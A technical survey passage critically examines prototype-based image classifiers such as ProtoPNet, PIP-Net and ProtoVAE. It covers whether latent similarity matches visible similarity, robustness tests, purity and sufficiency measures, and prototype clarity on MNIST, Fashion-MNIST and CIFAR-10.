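Real training images are usually the best choice for a domain expert who has to judge individual predictions. A dermatologist knows how to read a photograph of a mole but has no experience with decoded images, and may mistake the decoder's blur for a symptom. The display should include several training images per prototype, each with its latent distance to the prototype, so that the expert can notice when an image represents the prototype poorly.

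An engineer debugging a network needs to see the prototype vector itself. If a prototype has drifted into an empty region of latent space, a decoder is more likely to reveal this than the nearest training image, because the decoded picture may look odd. This test depends on the decoder reconstructing ordinary images well. On small images, a normalizing flow removes doubt about reconstruction. If the prototypes are distributions, the engineer should view random samples alongside each mean, with the sampling radius fixed beforehand.

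For part prototypes, the enlarged similarity map is good enough for a first look at cropped images. Anyone planning to delete a prototype or conclude that a classifier relies on background should first black out the marked pixels and, separately, the pixels around them, and compare how each changes the similarity. Anyone still choosing an encoder can avoid much of the trouble by picking one with a smaller receptive field or by covering parts of the training images.

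If the training images are confidential, nearest-image displays and projected patches are unsuitable because they show the actual images. Decoded prototypes are safer, but a decoder can still closely reproduce a training image when few others resemble it. Images from a generator like ProDG's are most useful for forming hypotheses. If they suggest that a classifier recognises tortoises by their shells, an engineer can cover the shell in an ordinary photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

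## Checking whether latent similarity matches visible similarity

A prototype-based explanation attributes the label to the input's resemblance to a prototype. If images with similar latent vectors don't look alike, the explanation misleads viewers even when the prototype images are clear and the scores are correct.

### What a continuous decoder leaves open

Li and colleagues argue that a continuous decoder turns close vectors into similar pictures, but this applies only to the pictures the decoder produces. An explanation requires that two images look similar when the encoder maps them to close vectors.

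Suppose an image has only two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the encoder adds them together. The opposite images (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both have the latent value 1, so both perfectly match a prototype at 1. A decoder trained equally often on the two images would learn to turn 1 into (0.5, 0.5), two grey pixels. It could turn 1.02 into (0.51, 0.51), so it can be continuous, as Li and colleagues require. The classifier still can't tell the two images apart, and the decoded prototype looks like neither of them.

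Images that look the same can also have very different latent values. Suppose the encoder instead subtracts the second pixel from the first and multiplies the result by 100. A person would see no difference between (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49), but their latent values are 0 and 2. With a prototype at 0, ProtoPNet's similarity function would give the first image a score of 9.21 and the second a score of 0.22.

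An accurate decoder limits how different two images with the same vector can be. The decoder produces one picture for both, so the distance between the images can't exceed the sum of their reconstruction errors. In the first example, each error is 0.71 and the images are 1.41 apart, which is the maximum. If the errors had been smaller, the images couldn't have shared a vector. However, training keeps these errors small only for images like those in the training set, and ProtoPNet has no decoder. An invertible encoder such as ProtoFlow's gives different images different vectors, but those vectors can still be close together when the images look nothing alike.

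### Moving a bird's head to its stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). They argue that its explanations are interpretable only if two patches are close in the network's latent space exactly when they look similar to a person. With ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 encoders, their networks correctly classified 75.8, 79.6 and 76.4 percent of the CUB bird photographs, respectively.

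The first experiment looked for patches that match in latent space but not to the eye. The researchers took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that would move the match somewhere else:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\Big[\text{average similarity at the new place} - \text{average similarity at the old place}\Big] \quad\text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

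The limit kept each colour value within 8 of its original on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. The researchers changed only the patches involved and refined the noise in 40 small steps. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had originally found on the head. It still classified the bird correctly.

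To measure how often this works, they used 200 correctly classified photographs and the five most similar prototypes for each. They counted a success if they could move at least one of the five to a different place. They succeeded on 99.5 percent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 percent with ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, but the rates are so high that they would probably still succeed on many photographs under a stricter one.

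When the researchers instead used noise of the same strength to change the predicted label, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero. The encoders are therefore fragile in general, and adding prototypes doesn't protect them. Because the researchers had to search for the noise, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches.

### Compression as a hidden clue

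The second experiment used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and leaves faint artefacts that people rarely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species to 20 percent quality, left those of the other 100 unchanged, and trained new networks on the combined set. A real dataset could end up with a similar mix by accident if its images came from several sources.

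They then showed the networks test photographs of the compressed species with and without compression. The two versions looked almost the same, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower without compression. Other prototypes often ranked highest instead, so the scores had not all shrunk in proportion.

The table shows test accuracy in percent. The last two columns are for networks trained with a random half of all their training images compressed, regardless of species.

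| Encoder | Compressed as in training | No compression | Random compression in training: same species compressed | Random compression in training: no compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

The accuracies in the first column are higher than those of the ordinary networks, probably because the artefacts reveal which half of the species a bird belongs to, leaving 100 candidates instead of 200. If accuracy on the untouched species stayed at about 80 percent, the networks recognised only 9 to 18 percent of the other birds once the artefacts were gone. An engineer who tested the network on images from the same sources would see high accuracy and sensible-looking matches between birds' heads.

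### Two replies in defence of prototypes

The networks may have failed because their training didn't prepare them for these disturbances. For compression, the evidence supports this explanation fairly well. After training with random compression, accuracy with and without artefacts differed by less than two percentage points. On uncompressed photographs, this training lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points and slightly raised it for ResNet-18, although Hoffmann and colleagues say that such countermeasures reduce accuracy. The similarity scores also became much steadier, though not completely stable. The evidence for that comes from plots of three photographs.

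Protecting against noise reduced accuracy much more. The researchers used adversarial training, which adds harmful noise to the training images. It lowered the success rate of their attack from 99.5 to 34.0 percent with ResNet-18 and from 93.0 to 27.0 percent with ResNet-34. But accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 percent and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent, respectively. They used a fast version of the method for ten epochs, so a more careful procedure might do better.

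Matching augmentation also requires knowing about the disturbance in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues knew compression was the problem because they had introduced it, but an engineer with scans from several hospitals may not know that one scanner leaves a faint pattern.

Another reply is that an explanation can be faithful even when it is hard to read. If the network matches a head prototype to a stomach, the similarity is in fact highest at the stomach and contributes to the label, so the display is correct apart from any errors in marking the patch. Nauta and Seifert likewise hold that explanations from built-in prototypes are correct by design.

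This is a reasonable answer to the noise experiment, where viewers can even tell from the odd explanation that something is wrong, but it is much less convincing for compression. There, the display correctly shows that a patch scored highly against a prototype, but not that the score depends on artefacts, so a viewer will naturally attribute the score to the bird's head. The explanation faithfully shows which prototype matched but not why, which is what someone looking for hidden clues needs to know.

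*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* describes a way to find part of the reason a model scores an image as similar to a prototype. The method changes the image's hue, texture, shape, contrast and saturation one at a time, and measures how each change affects the similarity score. If the score falls only when the hue changes, the prototype mainly represents a colour. The method requires five extra images for every image tested and can detect only the properties it changes, so an engineer who suspects that compression affects the score would have to add it as a sixth.

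### PIP-Net: training patches to keep their prototype

Training with random compression rewards the network for labeling both versions of an image correctly. PIP-Net, introduced by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues in 2023, also rewards the network for finding the same prototypes in both. They blame the semantic gap on the assumption, built into earlier networks, that images of the same class should contain the same prototypes.

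They illustrate the problem with cartoon scenes in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. ProtoPNet can classify every scene correctly with a single prototype meaning "sun or dog", where a person would expect a separate prototype for each. Its cluster cost only requires each happy scene to have some patch near some prototype of its class, so the encoder can satisfy it by giving suns and dogs the same vector. This resembles the two-pixel encoder, except that here training on the labels encourages the network to merge things that look different.

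For each cell of its grid, PIP-Net's encoder outputs one number per prototype, and a softmax turns these numbers into the probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype. PIP-Net uses these probabilities instead of distances to stored vectors. A prototype's presence score is its highest probability anywhere in the image. With the ConvNeXt encoder, the grid has 26×26 cells instead of ProtoPNet's 7×7, and there are up to 768 prototypes.

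In the first stage of training, the network receives no labels. It sees two altered versions of each image, changed in ways that a person would still consider similar. If $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ are the two sets of probabilities for the cell in row $h$ and column $w$, the alignment loss is

$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. For a patch with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) in one version and (0.8, 0.2) in the other, the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. If both versions have (0.5, 0.5), they agree perfectly but the loss is 0.69. It reaches zero only when both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype, so the loss rewards assignments that are both consistent and definite.

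The network could also reach zero by assigning every patch in every image to one prototype. A second loss term prevents this by penalising any prototype that doesn't appear in a batch of images. The penalty almost disappears once a prototype has appeared a few times, so a prototype for sky can be much more common than one for a beak.

Neither loss term directly prevents a "sun or dog" prototype. The alignment loss compares two versions of the same patch, so it never compares a sun with a dog. The lack of labels in the first stage discourages merging because nothing rewards it, and so does the presence of hundreds of other prototypes that must each respond to something. PIP-Net therefore trains directly for one half of Hoffmann and colleagues' condition, that patches which look alike should match, but only indirectly encourages the other half, that matching patches should look alike.

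The second stage adds the labels and a final layer, which computes each class score by multiplying the presence scores by their weights and adding the results. If two relevant prototypes have presence scores of 0.9 and 1.0 and weights of 4 and 3, they add 6.6 points to the class. Because no weight can be negative, the network can't classify by elimination, as the digit classifier does. The training formula also pushes unneeded weights to zero, which eliminates over 99 percent of them. On CUB, PIP-Net scored 84.3 percent with 495 prototypes in total, and on average only about four of them supported the predicted species in a given photograph.

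### How pure PIP-Net's prototypes are

Nauta and colleagues measured the purity of these prototypes as evidence that they have a visible meaning. For each prototype, they took the ten best-matching patches, each 32×32 pixels, and calculated the share that contained the centre of the same body part. A prototype has a purity of 0.9 if, for example, nine of its ten patches contain the centre of the bill.

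| Network | Encoder | Purity on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, first stage only | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, first stage only | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

PIP-Net's best purity score is about twice ProtoPNet's, but more than half of that improvement appears only when the encoder changes from a ResNet to ConvNeXt. With a ResNet, the first training stage, which aligns two versions of an image, produced less pure prototypes than ProtoPNet's, so alignment alone is evidently not enough. Training with labels then more than doubled the prototypes' purity. Nauta and colleagues suspect that ConvNeXt does better partly because it begins by dividing the image into patches.

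They also tested PIP-Net on PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined object parts. This time they counted every patch with a presence score above 0.5 and accepted any overlap with the part, and the average purity was 92 percent. PIP-Net's accuracy was 85 percent, compared with 91 percent for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

Purity measures whether a prototype's patches come from the same place on the object, but not which property of that place matters. A prototype that responded only to compressed bills could have perfect purity. A prototype for anything bright blue would score badly, even though a person could name it at once. Nauta and colleagues' results support the claim that most of PIP-Net's prototypes consistently pick out one part, which is narrower than their claim that PIP-Net "closes the 'semantic gap'".

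### Comparing networks under changes outside the patch

The spatial misalignment benchmark by Sacha and colleagues, which alters only the pixels outside the marked rectangle, can also be used to compare networks. It measures how much the similarity falls, how far the rectangle moves, and how many prototypes from other classes overtake the original one. A location change of 0 percent means that the old and new rectangles coincide, and 100 percent means that they don't overlap. These are the results on CUB without any countermeasures.

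| Network | Location change (%) | Fall in similarity (%) | Prototypes overtaking | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

The networks rank differently on each measure. ProtoTree's similarity falls much less than ProtoPNet's, but its accuracy falls the most. TesNet's similarity falls the least. TesNet scores a patch by projecting the patch's vector onto the prototype, and Sacha and colleagues think this similarity function is the main reason for its robustness. When they removed the loss terms that organise its latent space, the network remained about as robust.

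Part of TesNet's advantage may only reflect how the two similarity functions are scaled. ProtoPNet's function is very steep near a prototype, so a small movement in latent space can change its score a lot. If the squared distance grows from 0.02 to 0.05, the similarity falls from 3.93 to 3.04, or 23 percent, which is about the average fall in the table. The changes in location and accuracy are safer to compare.

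A countermeasure that works on one set of images can fail on another. Covering random rectangles of the training images helped ProtoPNet on birds but made almost no difference on car photographs, where the similarity fell by 28.4 percent without it and 28.3 percent with it. Adding the loss term that compares each image with its masked copy reduced the drop to 1.3 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

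### Explaining birds with pictures of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether a network needs meaningful prototypes. They used ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on a vision transformer, in which each prototype can combine up to four patches. They trained it on CUB and replaced every prototype with its closest match in latent space from a set of car photographs. After ten more epochs of training, the network classified birds by their similarity to pieces of cars.

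The table gives its accuracy on bird photographs in percent. The middle column shows accuracy with prototypes from 13 bird species not in CUB.

| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from unfamiliar birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the CaiT encoder, car prototypes worked as well as prototypes from unfamiliar birds. In one explanation from the DeiT-Small network, the most important evidence for a least auklet, a small seabird, was the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight. This similarity scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes seemed to match black wings to black car doors, or blue feathers to blue paint.

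The experiment shows that an eye and a headlight can be close in a latent space that classifies birds very well, so a high similarity to a picture of an eye doesn't prove that the network has recognised an eye. Engineers would ordinarily choose prototypes from the training images, so they would never see a headlight. When both pictures show birds, the viewer has no reason to doubt the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias.

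The network might also be accurate because it compares each image with about 2,000 fixed vectors, and its final layer could learn to classify birds from almost any set of that size. Repeating the experiment with random vectors would show how much the resemblance between bird parts and car parts contributes to its accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek's result is strong evidence that accuracy can't validate prototypes, but weaker evidence that every match between a bird and a car reflects a shared feature.

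Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls the training of a PIP-Net can make its explanations misleading. In their medical examples, the network changed its diagnosis in response to a planted mark, but the highlighted patches were often elsewhere in the image. Inspecting all the prototypes in advance might not reveal the problem, because the images used to display them don't contain the mark.

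PIP-Net's ability to reject unfamiliar images also proved less reliable than it first seemed. When Nauta and colleagues set a threshold at which a network trained on pets accepted 95 percent of pet photographs as familiar, it accepted only 0.9 percent of car photographs and 12.9 percent of bird photographs. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this kind of result with networks trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, which accepted about 65 percent of bird photographs. The comparison is inexact because the training images were different, but bird photographs should be even easier to tell from X-rays than from photographs of pets.

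Some researchers have hoped that prototypes would make it harder to trick a classifier into giving the wrong label, because an attacker would also have to produce a plausible explanation. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) describes attacks on a part-prototype network for reading ballots, carried out without access to its parameters. Measured by accuracy, the network was as vulnerable as conventional ones. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the explanations became implausible, so a person checking them might still have noticed some attacks.

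### Whether the displayed prototypes settle the prediction

Even if every match makes sense to a person, the display may leave out matches that affect the label. ProtoPNet typically shows only the ten or so most similar prototypes. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) ask how many prototypes an explanation must include to guarantee the prediction. They call an explanation abductive if every input that fits it receives the same label.

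Their example is a network with five prototypes and two classes, emperor penguin and royal penguin.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first image | Similarity, second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

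The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network labels it a royal penguin. If the display shows only the best match, the explanation is that the image contains a royal beak with a similarity of 8. The second image has the same best match and similarity, so it gets the same explanation, even though it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal and the network labels it an emperor penguin.

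To find an explanation that guarantees the label, one of their algorithms adds prototypes in order, from most to least similar. After each addition, none of the remaining prototypes can have a higher similarity than the last one added. The algorithm then tests the worst case by giving each of them the similarity within that limit that most favours the rival class. If the original class still wins, the explanation is sufficient.

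If only the royal beak's similarity is fixed, at 8, the three prototypes that favour the emperor could each be as high as 8, and the emperor would win by 96 points. The next prototype, the emperor's neck patch, has a similarity of 3, and once it is included, the remaining prototypes can't exceed 3. In the worst case, the emperor then scores 81 and the royal penguin 95, so two prototypes are enough. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because it shows how weak the evidence for that species is.

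Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven image sets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of prototypes this algorithm needed for five of the sets.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Needed for correct predictions | Needed for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | None in the sample |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
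| CUB | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Ten prototypes would be enough on average only on MNIST. But an average can't establish Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations for their networks are misleading. On the car photographs, for example, many correct predictions may need fewer than ten prototypes while a few need far more.

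The requirement is also strict. The worst case for the first penguin image combines a strong royal beak with an equally strong emperor beak, which no photograph of a single penguin is likely to contain. Fewer prototypes might be enough if the guarantee covered only combinations that real images produce. The results still show that a handful of prototypes rarely gives a formal guarantee and the prototypes left out can matter.

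Using distances between prototypes can sometimes shorten explanations, because one known distance limits many others. If a patch is at a distance of 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at a distance of 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average explanation from 41.4 similarities to 8.7. On CUB, the network compares each prototype with 49 patches, so a fair comparison counts pairs of patches and prototypes. Using distances reduced the average from 10,632 pairs to 671 for correct predictions, but raised it from 17,251 to all 98,000 possible pairs for wrong ones.

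On every dataset where the sample included wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer explanations than the correct ones. Soria and colleagues suggest using the length as a warning sign. An engineer could then check any prediction with an unusually long explanation, even though nobody could read the explanation itself.

### A checklist for engineers

Most of the following tests work on an ordinary set of test images. It helps to also run them on an unmodified ProtoPNet, because many of the scores are hard to interpret without a comparison.

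| Test | What to do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vectors | For each prototype, view images from the top and middle of its ranking | Images with similar scores have no visible feature in common |
| Harmless changes | Recompress, brighten or slightly shift each image | The similarity drops sharply or a different prototype takes first place |
| Image source | Process all test images in the same way, whatever their class or origin | Accuracy falls although the images look the same |
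| Reason for the match | Change hue, texture, shape, contrast and saturation separately | The score depends on a property that the displayed picture doesn't suggest |
| Small crafted noise | Search for invisible noise that moves a prototype's best match | A head prototype matches a stomach while the label stays the same |
| Surroundings | Change only the pixels outside the marked patch | The similarity falls or the marked patch moves |
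| Unrelated images | Give a bird classifier photographs of cars | Prototypes respond strongly and the network doesn't reject the images |
| Sufficiency | Count how many prototypes are needed to guarantee the label | The number is far larger than the number displayed |

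## Prototype clarity on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10

Researchers can test how image content affects prototypes by running one method on several image sets. Networks with a decoder suit this comparison best because the decoder converts the prototype itself into an image. KMEx displays training images instead, so its pictures are as sharp as the originals on every set, whatever its latent centres are like.

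Accuracy in these comparisons is measured by counting errors on test images, but the judgements of clarity have a weaker basis. Researchers described the prototypes below as sharp, blurry or abstract after looking at the pictures themselves, usually pictures from their own networks, and they knew which class each one stood for. None of these descriptions is based on a test in which other people had to name what they saw.

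### Digits and clothes in the same network

Li and colleagues trained the same network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST it classified 99.22 percent of the test images correctly, and they describe its decoded prototypes as sharp and mostly similar to real handwriting. The 15 prototypes include three 6s, three 2s, two 3s and one of every other digit. The 6s differ in their angle and in where the loop closes, and the 3s differ in their curves. The number of prototypes for a digit doesn't measure how many forms it has, since the 4 has only one prototype although some people write it with an open top and others with a closed one.

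The decoder also reproduces ordinary digits well, which is a reason to trust its pictures of prototypes. The squared error, summed over 784 pixels, averaged 4.22 per training image, or a typical error at each pixel of about 7 percent of the range from black to white.

The network scored 89.95 percent on Fashion-MNIST, within the 87.6 to 92.5 percent range of ordinary networks of similar complexity. Every class has at least one prototype, but the pictures have lost stripes, collars and fabric texture. A viewer can tell trousers from a bag but can't tell whether a prototype stands for plain or striped shirts.

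Li and colleagues conclude that the network has learned what matters for the task, and that the outline is more useful than fine detail. The missing stripes are only weak evidence for this, because the decoder averages out uncertain details. A collar also covers so few pixels that omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error. The vector could still contain information about the collar that the classifier uses, even if the decoder draws the collar too faintly to see. Shirts, pullovers and coats have similar outlines, so a network that separates them probably uses some detail inside the outline. An engineer could test this by erasing the collar from a picture of a shirt and checking whether the prediction changes.

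Other researchers have obtained similar accuracy when training the network. Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, trained it five times with each number of prototypes they tested. With 10, 30 and 50 prototypes, it averaged 99.0 to 99.1 percent on MNIST and 89.8 to 90.2 percent on Fashion-MNIST. Their figure of 90.0 percent for 15 prototypes on MNIST is probably a misprint for 99.0. Adding prototypes didn't improve accuracy. Vadillo and colleagues also found that even a set of 50 Fashion-MNIST prototypes was less varied and less meaningful than samples from their own network.

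### ProtoVAE's accuracy on five image sets

Gautam and colleagues compared ProtoVAE with other networks on five image sets, including CIFAR-10. For each set, all the networks in the table below used the same small encoder, with three to eight convolutional layers. The first results column is for an ordinary classifier with that encoder. SENN is a self-explaining network that learns concepts and illustrates them with training images. The figures are test accuracies in percent, averaged over four runs.

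| Dataset | Ordinary network | FLINT | SENN | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 94.7 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5 | 91.5 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 88.6 | 92.2 |
| QuickDraw | 86.7 | 82.6 | 79.3 | 58.7 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 67.8 | 84.6 |

Gautam and colleagues also quote published results for SITE, which generates new prototypes for every input. With a more complex encoder, SITE scored 98.8 percent on MNIST and 84.0 percent on CIFAR-10.

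ProtoVAE is slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on four datasets and 0.1 points less accurate on SVHN, so the paper's claim that it does better on all five is slightly overstated. Using prototypes evidently reduces its accuracy very little, if at all, even on CIFAR-10.

These accuracy figures don't reliably show which prototypes are clear to a person. ProtoVAE is less than three points more accurate on QuickDraw than on CIFAR-10, but Gautam and colleagues find its reconstructions of QuickDraw images visibly crisper than those of CIFAR-10 images.

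### Two very different scores for ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet's results in this table are suspiciously low. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it does only about as well as a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels. Gautam and colleagues attribute the low results to projection.

ProtoPNet reached 67.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the ProtoVAE comparison and 84.9 percent in the KMEx experiments, which several of the same researchers published a year later. The most obvious difference is the encoder, which was a network with four convolutional layers in the first case and a pretrained ResNet34 in the second.

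The ordinary classifier gained only 1.7 points from the ResNet34, while ProtoPNet gained 17.1, so a stronger encoder can't be the whole explanation. ProtoPNet seems to depend on starting from a latent space that is already well organised, which is how Chen and colleagues originally trained it. The settings may also have put it at a disadvantage. Gautam and colleagues took its learning rates and loss weights from an earlier publication and don't report tuning them for the small encoder. The KMEx experiments also used whole-image prototypes, and five per class instead of ten. Separating these causes would require training the same version of ProtoPNet with both encoders.

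The choice of encoder changes which network is more accurate. In the KMEx experiments, ProtoPNet beats ProtoVAE on CIFAR-10, but ProtoVAE still used its small encoder. Giving both networks a pretrained encoder wouldn't automatically make the comparison fair. When Gautam and colleagues tried ProtoVAE with a pretrained ResNet-18, its accuracy fell from 84.6 to 80.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and stayed the same on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. A prototype network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which encoder it used and whether that encoder was pretrained.

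### What Average Drop measures

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether the networks' pixel maps highlight the pixels that matter for a match. For every prototype, a network produces a map of how much each pixel contributed to the similarity. The researchers replaced the half of the pixels that the map ranked lowest and computed the similarity again. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s'$ the new one, then

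$$\text{Average Drop} = 100 \times \text{the average of } \frac{\max(0,\, s - s')}{s}$$

over all test images and all prototypes. If a similarity falls from 4.0 to 3.8, it contributes 5 percent. If it rises to 4.4, it contributes 0. A low score means that the network could lose the supposedly unimportant pixels without much effect on the match. The table shows averages over five random subsets of 1,000 test images.

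| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6 | 6.6 |

ProtoVAE does better on all three sets. The test differed between sets, so the scores don't reliably show whether explanations get worse as images get more complex. The researchers set the masked pixels to 0 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but replaced them with random values on CIFAR-10. If 0 means black, masking the least important half of an MNIST image changes very little, because most of the image is already black. If the researchers scaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1 before masking, 0 would mean mid-grey and the change would be larger. In either case, the random colours used on CIFAR-10 disturb the photograph.

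The average also includes every prototype of every class. On CIFAR-10, each image has 10 prototypes of its own class and 90 of other classes, so the score mostly measures matches that a viewer would never see.

This causes a bigger problem for a companion score, Average Increase, which is the share of similarities that rise after masking. Gautam and colleagues treat a high value as good, and on CIFAR-10 ProtoVAE scores 0.7 and ProtoPNet 0.5. But the score also improves if noise makes a photograph of a ship more similar to the prototypes for dogs and frogs, which does not make the explanation any better.

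In another test, the researchers started from a random image, restored the real pixels in the order of importance given by each model's maps, and tracked the predicted probability of the class. ProtoVAE's maps did better than ProtoPNet's on MNIST, QuickDraw and SVHN. On MNIST, ProtoPNet's ordering was worse than a random one. The researchers did not report this test for CIFAR-10, where another check of the maps would have been most useful.

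Both tests concern the pixels of the input image and don't measure how clear the prototypes are. A network could therefore get an Average Drop of 0 even if its prototypes decoded to unrecognisable smears.

### What ProtoVAE's prototypes look like

On MNIST, ProtoVAE's prototypes show recognisable forms of each digit, such as 2s with flat or rounded bottom strokes. On Fashion-MNIST, the sandal prototypes include both heels and flats. Gautam and colleagues also compared some prototypes with their three nearest training images. One prototype for 4 has an extended bar, and so do its neighbours. The comparison supports their view that a prototype represents a particular group within a class.

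They find that the prototypes are blurry on several datasets and blurriest on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the complexity of its classes. The network's reconstructions of ordinary test images are also blurrier on CIFAR-10 than on the other four datasets, so some of the blur would appear in any image this decoder produces. A fair test compares a prototype with the reconstruction of a single photograph, because only the prototype's additional blur is evidence about the prototype itself.

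Gautam and colleagues present the blur as partly an advantage. They argue that a blurred picture captures more variation than a single training image, which suggests that the prototype represents the true mean of a group. This may be right for a digit, since the average of several similar 4s is still a 4. It is less helpful for photographs. The three training images nearest to one CIFAR-10 dog prototype show white dogs on darker backgrounds, so the group has something in common. But a pale shape on a dark background could equally be a cat, and the blur removes the details that would distinguish the two. The argument also makes the claim hard to test, since both a sharp and a blurred prototype would count in the network's favour.

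Gautam and colleagues suggest also using the pixel maps where the prototypes are too blurred to be informative. In one example, a photograph of an aeroplane matches an automobile prototype at its wheels, at some wheel-like objects and in the sky. The match at the wheels makes sense to a person, but the match in the sky doesn't, and the map can't explain it.

CIFAR-10 prototypes can be made less blurry. Gautam and colleagues got sharper ones by using more prototypes per class or by giving reconstruction more weight in the loss, and one version of ProtoFlow produced fairly recognisable prototypes.

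### Street numbers, doodles and faces

The other three sets that Gautam and colleagues used fall between MNIST and CIFAR-10 in different ways.

SVHN is the closest match to CIFAR-10 in format, and ProtoVAE encodes each image from either set into 512 numbers. ProtoVAE had only five prototypes per class on SVHN, compared with ten on CIFAR-10, but each SVHN prototype still shows a single readable digit, even though many of the photographs include neighbouring digits. ProtoPNet's prototypes on SVHN are training images, so some contain several digits and the viewer has to guess which one is the labelled digit. Averaging probably helps ProtoVAE, because the labelled digit is always near the middle while its neighbours change from one photograph to the next. The comparison with CIFAR-10 isn't perfectly controlled, since the SVHN network had eight convolutional layers in its encoder and a matching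 decoder.

On QuickDraw, one prototype represents left-facing bananas. The explanations for individual drawings are less convincing. Gautam and colleagues compared a drawing of a dog with prototypes from three randomly chosen classes. The maps linked the dog's legs to an ant, its face to an apple and its ears to a cat. The researchers say this agrees with human concepts, but people are good at finding such resemblances once they know which two things to compare. In a stricter test, people would choose between the real map and one from a different prototype.

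Prototypes of photographs can be recognisable, as ProtoVAE's results on CelebA show. ProtoVAE classified 98.2 percent of the faces correctly as male or female, using 224×224-pixel images and 20 prototypes per class. The decoded faces differ in hairstyle, hair colour, skin colour, smile and apparent age, but their contours and backgrounds are blurred.

Some features are crisp more likely because of the reconstruction loss than because they matter to the classifier. The loss rewards the network for reproducing whatever it can, useful or not. Gautam and colleagues say instead that important features are crisp and less important ones, such as the background, are blurry. However, age and skin colour are crisp even though they don't separate men from women, so importance to the classifier can't be the reason.

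The CelebA pictures also don't show a problem with one prototype for the male class, which lies among the encoded images of women. Gautam and colleagues suggest that this prototype may help the network recognise men with long hair, who don't appear in the other male prototypes. A picture can't show a prototype's position, so they confirmed it by examining the latent space.

### Unclear prototypes on MNIST

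Simple images can produce unclear prototypes, although those in the examples so far seem clear. This happened in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, where García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) extended the network by Li and colleagues from one layer of prototypes to four and trained it on MNIST.

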